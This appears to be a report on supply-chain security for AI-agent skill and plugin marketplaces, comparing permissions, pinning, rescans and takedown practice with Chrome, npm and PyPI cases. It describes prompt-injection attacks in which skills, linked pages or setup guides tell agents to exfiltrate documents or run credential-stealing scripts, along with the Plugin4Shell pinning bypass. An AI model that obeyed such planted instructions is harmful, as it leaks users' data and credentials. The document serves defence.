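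An enforced permission list would make the author's declaration reliable, because the agent would block anything not on the list. An author who forgot to declare network access would find that the skill didn't work and correct the list. Authors would then probably make the opposite mistake and request too many permissions, as they do with phone apps. Reviewers could handle that more easily, because they would only have to decide whether a PDF summariser needs network access and could send it back if it doesn't.

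Permission to run shell commands would undermine such a list, because a shell can read files, open network connections and start other programs. Half the skills can use a shell, so many lists would amount to permission for everything. The agent vendor would also need a sandbox that limits what the shell can reach, for example to one folder and a few named web addresses. The PDF skill could then read the document and write a summary, but it could not send a copy elsewhere, even if every reviewer had missed the extra sentence. The weather skill that stole its users' keys could contact only its forecast service.

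Sandboxing would make some legitimate skills harder to use. The developer of a skill that searches the web can't list every address it will need in advance, and people who install a tool to manage their whole computer want it to have wide access. Users may also approve every request for more access to get their work done.

A sandbox also would not have stopped the main ClawHavoc attack on Macs, because users pasted the command into their own terminal, outside the agent. It would not stop the financial adviser skill either, because that skill needed only to fetch a list and display some links. Reviewers would still have to catch both by reading the instructions.

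## Controlling changes after approval

A tool can change after a reviewer approves it. Suppose the PDF skill is submitted without the sentence about copying documents and passes every check because it is harmless. It could still start sending documents to a stranger later. The publisher could add the sentence in version 1.1. If a server does the summarising, the publisher could change the program there without releasing a new version. If the skill tells the agent to read a web page for instructions, whoever controls that page could rewrite them. The publisher could also sell the project to someone with different intentions, or have their account stolen.

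Agent marketplaces are too new to show how often each of these happens. Chrome extensions have a much longer record, and researchers have archived hundreds of thousands of them.

### How Chrome extensions change

Google reviews extensions before they appear in the Chrome Web Store, and it reviews those that ask for broad permissions, such as access to every website, more thoroughly. It also reviews new versions. Chrome then installs them in the background, usually within hours, and asks the user again only if the new version needs additional permissions that trigger a warning. A user who installs an extension has in effect agreed to every later version that doesn't trigger one.

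Automatic updates are a sensible default because most people would never install a security fix by hand, but they deliver a malicious version just as quickly. Google's newer extension format, Manifest V3, requires an extension to carry all its code in the package so that reviewers can see what will run, but the agent skill format has no such rule.

### How long harmful extensions stay listed

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware between July 2020 and May 2023. On average, 380 days had passed between an extension's last update and its removal. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on how long the malware was available, because it may have arrived in an earlier version. The extensions had 280 million users in total, counting each person once per extension installed. One extension, TeleApp, stayed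 listed for eight and a half years after its last update.

Outliers like TeleApp pull up an average, so a median is more informative. For *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with the labels Google attaches to those it takes down. They estimated a median of 282 days between the release of a malicious version and its removal. Google removed at most 13% of rule-breaking extensions of all kinds within a month. The data end in March 2024, so Google may be faster now.

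Google also missed copies of extensions it had already removed. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with identical background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations, in January, February and March 2023, though none had received an update in that time. Moreno and colleagues found 17,021 extensions still available that closely resembled ones Google had taken down. Many of these are probably spam, since most of the largest groups consisted of near-identical wallpaper extensions.

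A removal in one store may have no effect in another. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) found 11 malicious counterparts in Microsoft's Edge store to extensions that Google had removed from its own store for malware. They had stayed there for an average of 551 days after the Chrome removal and had almost 134,000 users. When the researchers reported the seven that were still harmful and available in December 2025, Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day, so the delay was mainly in noticing them. Removal from Chrome is not always final either, since 104 extensions that Google had removed for malware later returned to its store.

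### Extensions that turned harmful

The best-documented hijacking hit Cyberhaven, a company that sells data protection software. Its chief executive gives the timeline in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024). On 24 December, an employee fell for a phishing message and gave attackers access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. A malicious version that could steal cookies and login sessions went live at 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December. Cyberhaven's staff noticed after about 22 hours and removed the package within another hour, but the code stayed active until 2:50 a.m. on 26 December. Chrome then delivered a clean version through the same automatic updates.

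RH-ISAC's *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* puts the reach at about 400,000 users. The number affected was probably lower, because only browsers that updated during those 25 hours received the malicious version, and many would have been switched off over Christmas. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that consultants hired by the company later identified more than 30 other extensions, with 2.6 million users, that the same campaign may have compromised. The company also complained that the store gave publishers few security controls. It couldn't sign its own extension, and each staff member had to turn on release notices separately.

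In the ShadyPanda case the publisher was the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports findings by Koi, the company that named ClawHavoc. Five extensions, including Clean Master, had worked normally since 2018. In mid-2024 an update made them download and run new code every hour, which gave the attackers control of 300,000 users' browsers. Koi published its findings about a year and a half later, in December 2025. The 4.3 million total also counts users of the group's other extensions, including WeTab, which had 3 million downloads on Edge. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware, lists a later Koi report that raises the total to 8.8 million browsers. Google and Microsoft have removed the extensions, Microsoft only after Koi's report.

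Google evidently keeps checking extensions after approval, since it took down 79% of the extensions that had left its store in the Moreno study (their developers withdrew the rest). But a typical delay of nine months gives an attacker plenty of time. Koi researcher Tuval Admoni blames stores for "static analysis at submission, trust after approval, no ongoing monitoring", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025), but the last part overstates the case.

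Digital Watch's *Over 2.3 million users hit by Chrome and Edge extension malware* describes similar recent cases, in which clean, useful extensions gained spyware in later updates. One, a colour picker with thousands of positive reviews, was still in both stores at the time of the report.

Two Chrome extensions that offered access to AI chatbots secretly collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) reports that more than 900,000 people downloaded them. The larger one, with 600,000 users, carried Google's "Featured" badge. Both became unavailable in the store after researchers reported them. In January 2026, ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) described a group called GhostPoster, which hid code inside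 logo images to get past security checks.

| Case | Reported reach | Timeline | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | About 400,000 users | Harmful version active for 25 hours | The publisher |
| Colour picker and related extensions, 2025 | 2.3 million users | Clean at first, harmful after later updates | Koi |
| Clean Master and four others, December 2025 | 300,000 users | Normal from 2018, harmful from mid-2024 | Koi |
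| AI chat collectors, December 2025 | Over 900,000 downloads | Removed after researchers' report | Outside researchers |
| GhostPoster, January 2026 | Over 840,000 installations on three browsers | Some active since 2020 | LayerX and Koi |

Google found none of these, but that is a poor measure of its overall performance, because the extensions it catches by itself rarely make the news. Koi and LayerX both sell protection against such extensions. The cases do show that a long clean history, good reviews and even a store's own badge are weak evidence about the version a user will receive next.

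### Changes behind an unchanged listing

A publisher can sometimes change what an approved tool does without releasing a new version. Add-ons for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, are also called skills, though they work differently from agent skills, and their code usually runs on a server the developer controls. For *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah, Andow and colleagues (2021) published a skill, waited for Amazon to approve it, and then changed the code on the server so that it asked users for additional information. The listing stayed the same. The test showed that developers can do this, but it didn't measure how many do.

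Remote MCP servers work the same way. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that a server can also change its function descriptions after a user has approved them, which changes the instructions the agent reads.

A skill's files can also link to a page that changes, as Air Security (AIR) demonstrated in June 2026. Its skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page using Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR got the skill accepted into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, then advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill told the agent to follow the documentation at an address that looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. Every scanner AIR tried passed the skill while the link still led to the genuine documentation. AIR then changed the page to tell agents to run a script,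 which only sent AIR the user's email address.

Nobody has confirmed AIR's count of 26,000 agents, and the company was launching its own managed marketplace at the time. The method is easier to check. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the files on GitHub and found the skill still there in September. Its instructions were to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing, and handle the details without troubling the user. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and Hoppe points out that an honest developer would write much the same instructions for a new product that changes often.

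A marketplace could respond by requiring skills to include any instructions they depend on, as Google did for Chrome extension code with Manifest V3. About 12% of published skills rely on outside instructions, so the rule would affect thousands of honest publishers. Their bundled copies would also go out of date. The marketplace could limit the rule to outside pages that tell the agent to install or run something.

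### Cloned skills on skills.sh

Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the July 2026 credential-stealing campaign on skills.sh. On 2 July someone copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. Three days later the copied skills, still unchanged, began collecting installations on skills.sh. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, and agents opened the guide only when they needed to install Paperclip.

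The skills were on the marketplace's trending list that day, with 46,600 installations between them. Nearly all of the campaign's 1.7 million installations therefore came after the skills had turned harmful, although the total doesn't show how many agents opened the guide. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that copies stay on users' machines until the users delete them.

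The same attacker also published two packages containing similar malware on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python code. Outside security teams reported one in under two hours and the other in under one hour, while the harmful skills lasted 22 days on skills.sh. Researchers and companies routinely scan new PyPI releases and share what they find, and the packages contained code that a scanner could recognise as stealing credentials. On skills.sh, the attack was a few lines of setup instructions in a secondary file. Two packages are a small sample, but the contrast suggests early detection depends on whether anyone examines new versions as they appear.

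### Pinning and its failure in 2026

The usual defence against changed files is pinning, which fixes an installation to the exact version that was reviewed. Many plugins are stored with Git, which records each saved state of a project as a "commit" and gives it a long identifier calculated from its contents. Changing any file produces a different identifier, so a marketplace can list the identifier of the commit it reviewed, and an agent that installs only that commit should get exactly the files the reviewer saw.

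In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, had never checked that they got the right commit. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could create a Git branch, a line of development that can change at any time, and name it with the pinned identifier. When the agent asked for that identifier, Git could return the attacker's branch instead, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a variant of the same flaw.

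The attacker must control the plugin's repository, through a stolen login or a publisher who has turned malicious. GitHub rejects branch names of this form, so the main version of the attack needed a plugin hosted outside GitHub. AIR's phrase "millions of agents affected" refers to agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, while Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when the flaw was disclosed. Google retired Gemini CLI without patching it. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default, so before the fix an attacker could have replaced an installed plugin without any action by the user.

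The fix is for the agent to compare the identifier of the downloaded files with the pinned one and stop if they differ. Only the agent's vendor can add this check, because the agent does the downloading. A marketplace that promises reviewed versions therefore relies on software it may not control, and should test whether each agent it serves refuses a substituted version.

Repository takeovers are a separate problem. AIR also reports, again from its own figures, that hijacked repositories exposed 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Correct pinning would protect people who had installed a reviewed version, but not new users of a marketplace that always serves the latest files.

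### OpenAI's daily scans

Nobody can pin a remote server, because its publisher runs it. OpenAI instead scans each published plugin's server every day and keeps an approved copy of the server's function descriptions. If a description changes, automated checks examine the new version. If it passes, it goes live without any action by the publisher. If the checks flag it, OpenAI holds the change and ChatGPT keeps using the old description. New functions stay unavailable until OpenAI approves them. OpenAI decides on each function separately, so holding one change doesn't block the others.

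Publishers can request an immediate scan after a change, which shortens the wait for an honest correction. They can also appeal, but automatic updates to the server's functions stop until the appeal ends. OpenAI advises publishers to keep the server working with the approved descriptions in the meantime. Publishers who want to change skills or listing details have to upload a new package, which goes through its own checks and review.

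This system gives good protection against a server that changes its description to mislead the model. Suppose the description of the `extract_text` function for PDFs gains a line telling the agent to include the user's saved passwords. OpenAI would probably hold the change, and even if the checks missed it, the change would be recorded. The protection is much weaker if the description stays the same and the server starts keeping a copy of every PDF it receives. OpenAI can't see that from outside, just as Amazon couldn't see the changed Alexa code until the skill said something different. For remote servers, the safer control is to limit what data the agent sends.

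### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Works against | Does not stop | Effect on a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning, with the agent checking the files | New file versions, whoever releases them | Changes on a server or a linked page | Users stay on the old version until someone approves the new one |
| Reviewing every update | Changes a careful reader would notice | Whatever first review also misses | Waits in the review queue |
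| Delaying releases for a few days | Attacks that somebody spots quickly | Attacks that stay hidden for months | Waits for the full delay |
| Re-scanning listed tools | Changed descriptions and links, newly recognised malware | Behaviour the scan does not trigger | None |
| Alerts when ownership changes | Sold or transferred projects | Stolen logins, owners who turn hostile | None, unless the alert also holds updates |

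Reviewing every update would take a lot of work, but less than one might expect. The Moreno collection contains about 2.5 versions of each extension. At ten minutes each, its 902,532 versions would take about 150,000 hours to review, or 19 full-time reviewers over the four years. Reading only the changes would be quicker and would often reveal more. For example, an instruction to send documents to an outside address is much easier to notice when it is the only change than when it is one sentence in a long skill.

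A short delay would probably have protected most users in the Cyberhaven case, provided that the company's staff, who took 22 hours to notice the release, would also have noticed it while it was still waiting to go out. PyPI's record suggests that scanners can detect malicious releases before anyone is harmed. A delay would not have helped ShadyPanda's users, because nobody reported the update for a year and a half. Catching that update would have required a reviewer to ask why a cleaning tool suddenly needed to download and run code every hour.

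Re-scanning takes little effort, and operators should do it whatever other controls they choose, but they shouldn't rely on an antivirus engine alone. When Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware, VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them, and its engines detected only about 1%. It works better to search the catalogue for close copies each time the operator removes something. A re-scan should also fetch linked pages from addresses that attackers won't recognise, since a hostile site can show a clean page to a known scanner.

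Some research supports ownership alerts. Chaudhry and colleagues found that malicious extensions change their names and their developers' names more often, and more substantially, than other extensions do. Honest companies also merge and rebrand, so an alert should lead to a review of the next update, not a removal. An operator won't otherwise hear about a private sale in which the buyer takes over the login, so it could require publishers to report sales and treat a new payment account, domain or signing key as a sign of one.

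### When the update is the fix

Every remedy that slows malicious updates also slows good ones, and how much that matters depends on how quickly attackers exploit known weaknesses. In an invented example, a marketplace delivers 10,000 updates a year, each to 1,000 installations. Ten of the updates are malicious, and 300 fix weaknesses that attackers are already exploiting. A three-day delay lets researchers catch seven of the ten malicious updates. If each of those seven would have compromised one in five installations, the delay prevents 1,400 compromises.

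The delay also leaves 300,000 installations open to attack for three extra days. If attackers break into one in 1,000 of them each day, the delay adds 900 compromises but is still worthwhile. At two in 1,000, it adds 1,800 and does more harm than good. An operator would therefore want to know both rates before imposing a fixed delay on everything, but neither is available for agent tools.

Letting security fixes skip the delay would help, but attackers would soon label their updates as security fixes. A person could read the urgent ones, which would take 150 hours a year for the 300 fixes in the example, at half an hour each. To keep every publisher from claiming urgency, the operator could ask for a public record of the weakness and a change small enough to read in that time. If an update removes a malicious version, as Cyberhaven's did, the operator should send it out immediately, because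 the attacker's code keeps running until the update arrives.

Publishers often delay fixes far longer than any marketplace would. Hsu and colleagues followed 184 extensions that other researchers had found vulnerable in 2021. Two years later, half were still in the Chrome Web Store with the same weakness. Faster review would not have helped their users, because the publishers had not submitted a fix.

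## Taking down a harmful tool

Some harmful tools will get past review and update checks, so an operator needs a way to remove them quickly. Suppose a user reports that the PDF skill is sending documents to a stranger. The operator judges how urgent the report is (triage) and blocks new installations while it investigates (quarantine). If it confirms the harm, it removes the skill, blocks the publisher's account and searches the catalogue for copies. People who installed the skill still have it, so someone must disable or delete it for them and warn them about what data it may have leaked. A public advisory helps other marketplaces and security software recognise the skill. The publisher needs a way to appeal in case the operator is wrong.

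npm and PyPI, the main catalogues of JavaScript and Python code, have much more experience of this than any agent marketplace. They also store the code of many MCP servers, so agent marketplaces already depend on their takedowns.

### How PyPI quarantines a project

Any logged-in PyPI user can report a project through a button on its page. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) explains that requiring a login helps the staff track reports and prevent abuse. Selected security researchers, called Observers, can submit reports directly from their own software. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler. A handful of volunteer administrators and the outside reporters do the rest of the work, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

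Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with a harmful project mainly by deleting it, which they could rarely undo. *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes the gentler option they have had since then. Quarantine hides a project from the index that installation programs consult and stops its owner from changing it. An administrator can later restore or delete the project. The controls are simple enough to use from a phone, because administrators often have to act at night or on holiday. Publishers can yank their own releases, but this is a weaker remedy because installation programs can still install a yanked release.

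By the end of December 2024, PyPI had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI bans, and its owner fixed it after PyPI contacted them. The low rate of reversals may mean that the administrators were very accurate, or that they waited for more evidence than a reversible step like quarantine requires.

PyPI planned to respond faster by quarantining a project automatically once enough credible reports arrived. Under one proposal, reports from two Observers, or from one Observer and one ordinary user, could trigger a quarantine. All reports from ordinary users would together count as one, so a rival publisher could not take a project offline by reporting it from a dozen accounts. The automatic system was running by March 2026.

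### What the response times leave out

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. The slowest took four days (PyPI, 2025).

In August 2024, PyPI (2024) reported that the time malware stayed available had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes, though one report over the 4 July holiday still took just over four days. Socket, a security company, noted at about the same time that PyPI had resolved over 90% of reports within 24 hours since August 2023, so most of the improvement came before 2025. Older research cited by Liu and colleagues found that 74.8% of malicious PyPI packages had reached end users. Some companies also keep their own copies of the index, called mirrors, which can go on supplying a package that PyPI has deleted until someone updates them.

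All the recent figures measure time from when somebody sends a report, but the time before that can be just as long. In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to add malware to two widely used packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. The malware searched for passwords and keys as soon as someone installed it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives both timelines. The first report about LiteLLM arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times. For Telnyx, the first report arrived 1 hour 45 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 57 minutes later.

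PyPI quarantined Telnyx automatically, but took longer to do so after the first report than it did with LiteLLM. The system probably had to wait for enough trusted reporters to agree. In the LiteLLM case, 13 users had complained, which PyPI says sped up its response. An operator that relies on automatic quarantine therefore needs enough reporters watching at all hours.

Both cases also exposed a limit that PyPI had knowingly accepted in 2024. It quarantined whole projects because most malicious projects contained only malware. When attackers add one bad release to a popular package, quarantining the project also blocks the good releases that other software needs.

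### Worms and hijacked accounts on npm

GitHub owns npm, and its staff remove malicious packages that they find or that security companies report. npm has far more of these to remove than PyPI does. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, about 90% of them on npm. Its detections on PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891.

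In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then infected more developers. VerSprite's *NPM Supply Chain Attack* dates the first infected package to 14 September and the public disclosure to the next day. More than 180 packages were infected by 16 September and more than 500 by 18 September, so most of the spread came after the disclosure.

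GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained the malware, according to Cyber Daily's *GitHub to address npm supply chain* (2025). The block was essential because the worm could use each stolen login to publish new copies as fast as staff deleted old ones. On 23 September, nine days after the first infected package appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), which advised organisations to strengthen their logins and block connections to a domain the worm used. ReversingLabs counted over 1,000 compromised packages across the worm's two waves and estimated that the campaign had exposed 25,000 GitHub repositories.

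Attackers can also do a lot of damage with a single stolen account. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used one to publish two harmful versions of axios, a library for sending web requests. The malware was in a separate package that axios would install automatically. Patch Day Alert's *Three hours was the good outcome* reports that Socket's scanner flagged that package within six minutes of its release, before the first harmful version of axios appeared. The axios versions still stayed up for about three hours, with estimates ranging from 2 hours 54 minutes in that account to 3 hours 30 minutes from the security company Endor Labs. Unlike PyPI, which has an automatic quarantine, npm had no rule for immediately holding a package when an outside company warned about it.

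Less than two months later, a compromised maintainer account released 639 malicious versions of @antv packages in one hour, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026). In late July GitHub announced that npm would scan packages before anyone could install them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for manual review. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but pointed out that GitHub's existing detection was missing hundreds of malicious packages a day. Running the same detection earlier would not necessarily catch more.

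A week after that announcement, ChainDrop, another descendant of Shai-Hulud, spread through npm. The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the developer of keyv, a caching library with more than 150 million downloads a week. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) gives a timeline for 4 August. The harmful version of keyv appeared at 09:35 UTC, and somebody raised a public alarm at 10:18. npm began deleting infected packages at 10:39 and had restored a safe version of keyv by about 11:15. By 13:20 the worm had reached 444 packages, most of them at 10:39 or later. At 18:10 users would still get an infected version of two packages by default.

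Likhith counted 2,212 infected versions in the ChainDrop attack, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported over 1,300 two days later. According to The Next Web's *A worm tore through npm by making the malware look perfectly legitimate*, even the lower figure would make it one of npm's largest attacks.

ChainDrop also got around a defence that GitHub had promoted after the first worm. In *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), GitHub promised stricter logins and wider use of trusted publishing, in which a project's own release workflow publishes the package. The ChainDrop attacker pushed harmful code into the project and let the workflow release it. The released package had a valid certificate of origin, which proves where a package came from but not that the developer approved it. Since May,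 GitHub has offered staged publishing, which holds a release until a person approves it with a second login step. That might have stopped the first ChainDrop releases, but it is optional.

In September the publish-time scan missed malware that researchers had already documented. Woollacott reports that, 111 days after the @antv attack, the security company Aikido found four new packages carrying the same file. A scanner can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, so such copies are among the easiest malware to catch. Operators should check every upload against everything they have already removed before they spend money on more advanced detection.

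When a publisher's account has been hijacked, the operator should revoke the account's credentials, return control to the owner and then look for other packages the attacker released with the same login. Banning the developer of keyv, for example, would have punished a victim and made it harder to release a clean version.

### Removal, placeholders and advisories

npm can remove a single bad version and leave the others, as it did with axios, whose users could return to the previous version. When a package exists only to do harm, npm can put a security placeholder in its place. This is a harmless package that keeps the name occupied, so another attacker can't register it and reach anyone whose software still asks for it. Endor Labs lists a placeholder for the package that carried the axios malware. PyPI can achieve the same by banning the name.

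An advisory is a public, machine-readable record of which versions of a tool are harmful. Security tools can compare it with the packages installed on a company's computers to find copies that remain after the original is taken down. Without an advisory, someone who already has a malicious package may never find out. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source security problems, covers an npm package that imitated an official MCP server for the Postgres database. When installed, the package ran code that sent details of the user's computer to an outside address. In October, eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported on eight malicious packages, some of which had no advisory.

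Users can't rely on advisories to detect malware that removes its own traces. The axios malware replaced its own files with clean ones, so the United Nations University warned that neither npm's audit command nor inspecting the installed folder would reveal it. Users had to check whether they had installed axios during the three hours when the harmful versions were available. Operators should therefore publish the exact times when harmful versions were available, as well as the version numbers.

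Users sometimes also need to be told what to do first. ChainDrop installed a watcher that ran more of the attacker's code when the victim cancelled a stolen GitHub token, so Likhith told victims to remove the watcher before changing their credentials. Following the usual advice to change them immediately could have triggered that code. The worm also added startup commands for Claude Code and the VS Code editor to the keyv repository. Developers who opened the infected code could have run the malware without installing anything from npm, so GitHub had to clean up the repository as well as the package.

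### The malicious email server

The first known malicious MCP server in real use was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Someone had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it had never published its server there.

The Hacker News reports that a developer called phanpak uploaded the npm package on 15 September 2025. The first 15 versions were harmless, but version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi, whose software flagged the change, wrote that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns bad, though by these dates this one was legitimate for two days.

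Koi contacted the developer and reported the package to npm. The developer did not reply but soon deleted the package, before npm had acted. In Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025), Koi's researcher suspects the developer was trying to destroy evidence. An operator should keep a private copy of any package that a publisher deletes, so that investigators can still examine it. The operator should also examine the publisher's other packages. In this case, the publisher, phanpak, had 31 others on npm.

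The public advisory, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared on 26 September, nine days after the harmful version was released. Deleting the package had not affected installed copies, which kept sending emails to the developer. The Stack reported that users had to remove the server themselves and change any passwords that might have appeared in their emails.

Nobody knows how many people were affected. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day in total. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads across all versions, including the harmless ones, and some of those may have come from automated systems. The real number of organisations is probably lower than Koi's estimate, but even a few dozen could have leaked password resets and invoices.

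### Takedowns in agent marketplaces

Signed-in users can report a ClawHub listing for reasons including malware, impersonation and undeclared permissions. If a tool is only badly written, OpenClaw tells users to contact its publisher. For serious problems, staff can place a listing or a whole account on hold, which may hide existing listings and make new ones start out hidden. ClawHub can also block downloads, cancel the publisher's access tokens and ban the account. It does not promise a warning first in obvious cases, which is sensible because a warning would give an attacker time to publish more. ClawHub's rules also forbid uploading removed material again without fixing it.

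OpenClaw's moderation page sets no deadline for dealing with a report. When staff confirm that a skill is malicious, they should search for everything else the same account has published, since the 60 ClawHavoc packages that remained after the project's clean-up all came from one account.

The MCP Registry does much less. Its policy is to remove only illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. It leaves up servers with known security weaknesses and tells marketplaces that copy its entries to expect "minimal-to-no moderation". When it removes a server, it marks the entry as deleted but usually keeps the information readable, so that those marketplaces can see the change and drop the server too.

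Taking down one MCP server may therefore require several organisations to act. If the registry had listed postmark-mcp and marked it as deleted, anyone who knew the package's name could still have installed it from npm. If npm had deleted it first, other catalogues could have kept listing a server that no longer existed, which is less dangerous but gives users no warning. An operator that confirms malware should first tell the code host, because that stops the most installations, and then tell the registry and the other marketplaces.

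The catalogues that Liu and colleagues studied have the same problem. The catalogues removed 147 of the 157 malicious skills within 30 days of the researchers' report, and the researchers say that all 157 are now "removed or deindexed". A skill that was only deindexed may still be on GitHub. The researchers also say that the skills went unflagged for about three months before the report.

| Case | Time to first warning | Time until removal or quarantine | Reach |
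|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, PyPI, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 harmful downloads |
| Telnyx, PyPI, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | Not given in PyPI's report |
| axios, npm, March 2026 | 6 minutes, for the package carrying the malware | About 3 hours | About 100 million downloads a week, all versions |
| keyv, npm, August 2026 | 43 minutes | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Over 150 million downloads a week, all versions |
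| postmark-mcp, npm, September 2025 | Within 9 days | Within about 9 days | 1,643 downloads, all versions |
| Cloned skills, skills.sh, July 2026 | About 22 days | About 22 days | Up to 1.7 million installations |

The last two cases lasted far longer than the others because people took longer to notice them. The comparison is not a fair test of the marketplaces, since popular packages attract many users and security companies. But it does suggest that agent marketplaces would gain more from recruiting trusted reporters, as PyPI has, than from answering reports a few hours faster.

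Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that GitHub now delays new dependency versions by three days by default. That delay is long enough to avoid the four package attacks in the table, but not postmark-mcp or the cloned skills.

### Switching off installed copies

In an invented example, people install a harmful tool at a steady rate of 12,000 a day. If the operator removes it after 4 hours, there are 2,000 copies; after 24 hours, 12,000; and after 30 days, 360,000. Suppose the tool does some harm every day it runs, as postmark-mcp did, and the average owner takes 20 days after the removal to delete it. The table compares this case with one where the agent vendor can disable every copy at the moment of removal.

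| Removal after | Copies installed | Total days of use with remote disabling | Total days of use without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2,000 | About 170 | About 40,000 |
| 24 hours | 12,000 | 6,000 | 246,000 |
| 30 days | 360,000 | 5.4 million | 12.6 million |

An operator that takes a day to remove a harmful tool but can disable installed copies does better than one that removes it in four hours but can't disable them. The advantage is much smaller for malware like LiteLLM's, which steals credentials at installation, because disabling the tool would not recover them. Only faster removal would reduce the number of victims.

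Chrome can disable extensions that Google has identified as malware. An agent could do something similar by regularly downloading a list of harmful tool versions and refusing to load any of them. If the agent compared the list with its own files, the vendor would not need to know what each user had installed. Attackers could avoid the list by changing a few words in each copy of a skill, so the vendor would also need to block by publisher or by web address.

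OpenAI should be able to withdraw a harmful function for everybody at once when a plugin uses a remote server, because ChatGPT can use only the functions that OpenAI has approved. Skills that users have copied onto their own computers are harder to disable. The powers that OpenClaw lists for ClawHub include blocking downloads and installations, but not disabling copies that people already have. An employer that uses Anthropic's managed settings could withdraw some harmful tools from its own staff by removing a harmful MCP server from its list of allowed servers.

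Shutting down the attacker's address would sometimes work just as well. If the company hosting the domain that received the postmark-mcp emails had taken it offline, every installed copy would have stopped leaking, even if its owner didn't know about the attack. The makers of ChainDrop seem to have anticipated this kind of shutdown. Their malware looked up its current server address on the Ethereum blockchain, where no hosting company can delete it.

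### Mistakes, false reports and appeals

A wrong removal can cut off an honest publisher's users and break other software that depends on the tool. Rivals may also deliberately file false reports. PyPI limits the weight of ordinary users' reports, and ClawHub warns that it may act against accounts that abuse its reporting system. The operator can also require stronger evidence for actions that would do more damage if they were mistaken. Two credible reports may be enough to put a one-day hold on a new skill with ten users, but deleting it or banning its author should require a person to confirm the harm.

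ClawHub lifts a hold when it confirms a false positive, and publishers with banned accounts can appeal through a form. If a scanner blocks a release as malicious, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. The MCP Registry takes appeals through public posts on its GitHub page. This lets outsiders see how the maintainers decide, but a publisher may not want to discuss an accusation of malware in public.

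If OpenAI rejects a plugin, the publisher can appeal by replying to the rejection email. If automated checks hold a change to a published plugin's server, the publisher can press an appeal button, and the review team considers all the changes held in that scan together. This appeal does not cover changes to the plugin's package, its sign-in method or the server's general instructions.

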